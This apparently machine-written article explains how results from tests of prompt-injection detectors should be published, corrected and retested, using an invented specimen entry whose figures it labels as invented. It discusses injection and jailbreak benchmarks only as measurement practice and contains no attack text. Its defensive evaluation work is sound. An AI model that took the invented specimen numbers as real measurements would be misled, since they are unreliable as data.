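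### Papers, leaderboards, CI pages and directories

| Format | Who can correct an entry | Do old values stay visible? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated paper | The authors, in a new version | Yes, if the host keeps every version | Readers may find only the first version |
| Live leaderboard | The organisation that runs it | Only if it keeps an archive | Old and new results can look alike |
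| CI-generated results page | The maintainers, and anyone can propose a correction if the code is public | Yes, if each run adds a record | Faulty runs appear as quickly as sound ones |
| Product directory | The directory's editors | Usually not | It may contain no measurements |

A paper has room to explain the method, and its date shows how old the results are. Goehausen and Sousa promise to publish a revised version when they retrain Gate AI or a dataset changes, and not to edit existing figures, so that readers can see what changed.

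However, a paper's date can hide the age of results copied from elsewhere. Goehausen and Sousa took their Lakera Guard figures from papers posted between September 2024 and March 2026. They acknowledge that the comparison applies only to the versions tested in those papers, but the single label "Lakera Guard" covers about a year and a half of possible updates. Their largest lead on the deepset prompts, 30.2 points of F1, is over the detector Vigil. According to Agent Security Index, Vigil's developers last changed its code in January 2024.

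A live leaderboard is quicker to update than a paper, but if its operator overwrites a number, nobody can check a claim that cites the old one. The operator could prevent this by dating each row, listing corrections and keeping a downloadable copy of every past table.

A CI job can build the history automatically by adding a dated record to the page after each run. Frequent runs can be cheap. Running BELLS-O's 1,400 requests once through all eight general models whose cost Waibl and colleagues measured comes to about $2.07, or $108 for a year of weekly runs. A person still has to investigate sudden changes before readers treat them as evidence about a product.

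The maintainers should store each detector's complete replies, so that they can apply new scoring code to old runs. Waibl and colleagues could do this only partly, because their files from the jailbreak test don't record why a reply ended. They had to assume that every empty reply from a Claude model was a block by Anthropic's safety filter.

A directory is useful for tracking the products themselves. Agent Security Index shows when it last checked each product and offers a weekly email about changes in price, ownership and features. It records that Lakera Guard is now called Check Point AI Guardrails, a name that older rankings don't include. Statements of interests can also go out of date. The directory reports that the company Harvey announced in September 2026 that it was acquiring Guardrails AI, which publishes the AI Guardrails Index.

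Most testers would probably do best to explain the method in a paper and publish the results on a CI-generated page. The page can also list former names and discontinued products, as a directory does.

### A specimen entry

The entry below is for an invented product, and all its numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Detector X, version 4.1, hosted service |
| Test date | 12 October 2026 |
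| Threshold | 0.82. The testers chose it on 3,000 benign emails outside the test set, aiming for an FPR of 1%. The vendor's default is 0.50. |
| Test data | Version 2.3, with 600 attacks and 2,000 benign texts. Labels follow adversarial form. The file's hash is public. |
| Scoring code | Version 1.4 |
| Detection rate | 533 of 592 attacks, 90.0% (95% interval 87.4–92.2%) |
| Direct injections | 287 of 300, 95.7% |
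| Indirect injections | 246 of 292, 84.2% |
| False-positive rate | 24 of 1,996 benign texts, 1.2% (95% interval 0.8–1.8%) |
| Failed calls | 12 after one retry: 8 indirect injections and 4 benign texts. The rates above exclude them. Counting them as "not flagged" gives a detection rate of 88.8% and an FPR of 1.2%. |
| Latency | Median 85 ms, 95th percentile 310 ms. One text at a time from a server in Frankfurt, including network time. Median length 140 words. |
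| Cost | $0.40 per 1,000 texts, at the list price on the test date |
| Funding and interests | A university grant paid for the test. The vendor gave $200 of free usage. No tester works for a detector company or owns shares in one. Checked on 12 October 2026. |
| Vendor's comment | 20 October 2026: the vendor recommends a threshold of 0.70 for email and disputes three labels. The testers reviewed the labels and kept them. |
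| Corrections | 22 October 2026: median latency changed from 58 to 85 ms, because the first figure left out network time. |
| Previous result | Version 4.0, 14 April 2026, same data, code and threshold: 530 of 600 attacks (88.3%), 18 of 2,000 benign texts (0.9%), no failed calls |
| Next test | January 2027, or earlier if the vendor announces a new version |

Readers can use the counts to check a claim of progress. The detection rate seems to have risen from 88.3 to 90.0 percent since April, but the new version failed to return a verdict on eight attacks, and the older one had no such failures. If the mail assistant passes a message on whenever the detector fails, those eight count as misses, and the gain shrinks to half a percentage point.

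In BELLS-O's content-moderation test, gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on 19.7 percent of requests. Waibl and colleagues consider such a system unusable, however accurate its other verdicts are. A detection rate calculated only from the usable verdicts would leave out the failed calls.

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the measure buyers are most likely to find missing from existing publications. When Goehausen and Sousa counted the measures available in published results for rival detectors, F1 and recall were the most common and FPR was the rarest. If nobody published the old version's FPR, a later tester can't compare a new version with the old one at the same FPR.

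### Reporting rules and retests

Some items in the specimen follow advice from official and professional bodies. AMTSO's draft documentation rules are meant for agent security products but are equally suited to detectors that only read text. NIST's call for continuous evaluation supports setting a date for the next test.

Conferences also have reporting rules. In the revised BELLS-O paper, Waibl and colleagues include the author checklist from NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. Its first question is whether the claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Asking this about the first version could have exposed the conflicting statements on cost. But authors complete the checklist only once, so it doesn't cover claims that become wrong after publication.

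Testers need a rule for when to retest. They should retest when a detector has a new version or default threshold, when labels are corrected, or when the scoring code changes, although a scoring change may only require rescoring the stored replies. If nobody repeats the test by the promised date, the page can automatically mark the entry as out of date and drop it from the current ranking.

Sometimes a retest is impossible. xAI withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast before Waibl and colleagues began their repeated runs, so they could report only its earlier jailbreak and injection results. These results should stay online with their original date and a note that the product is no longer available, because other papers may still cite them.
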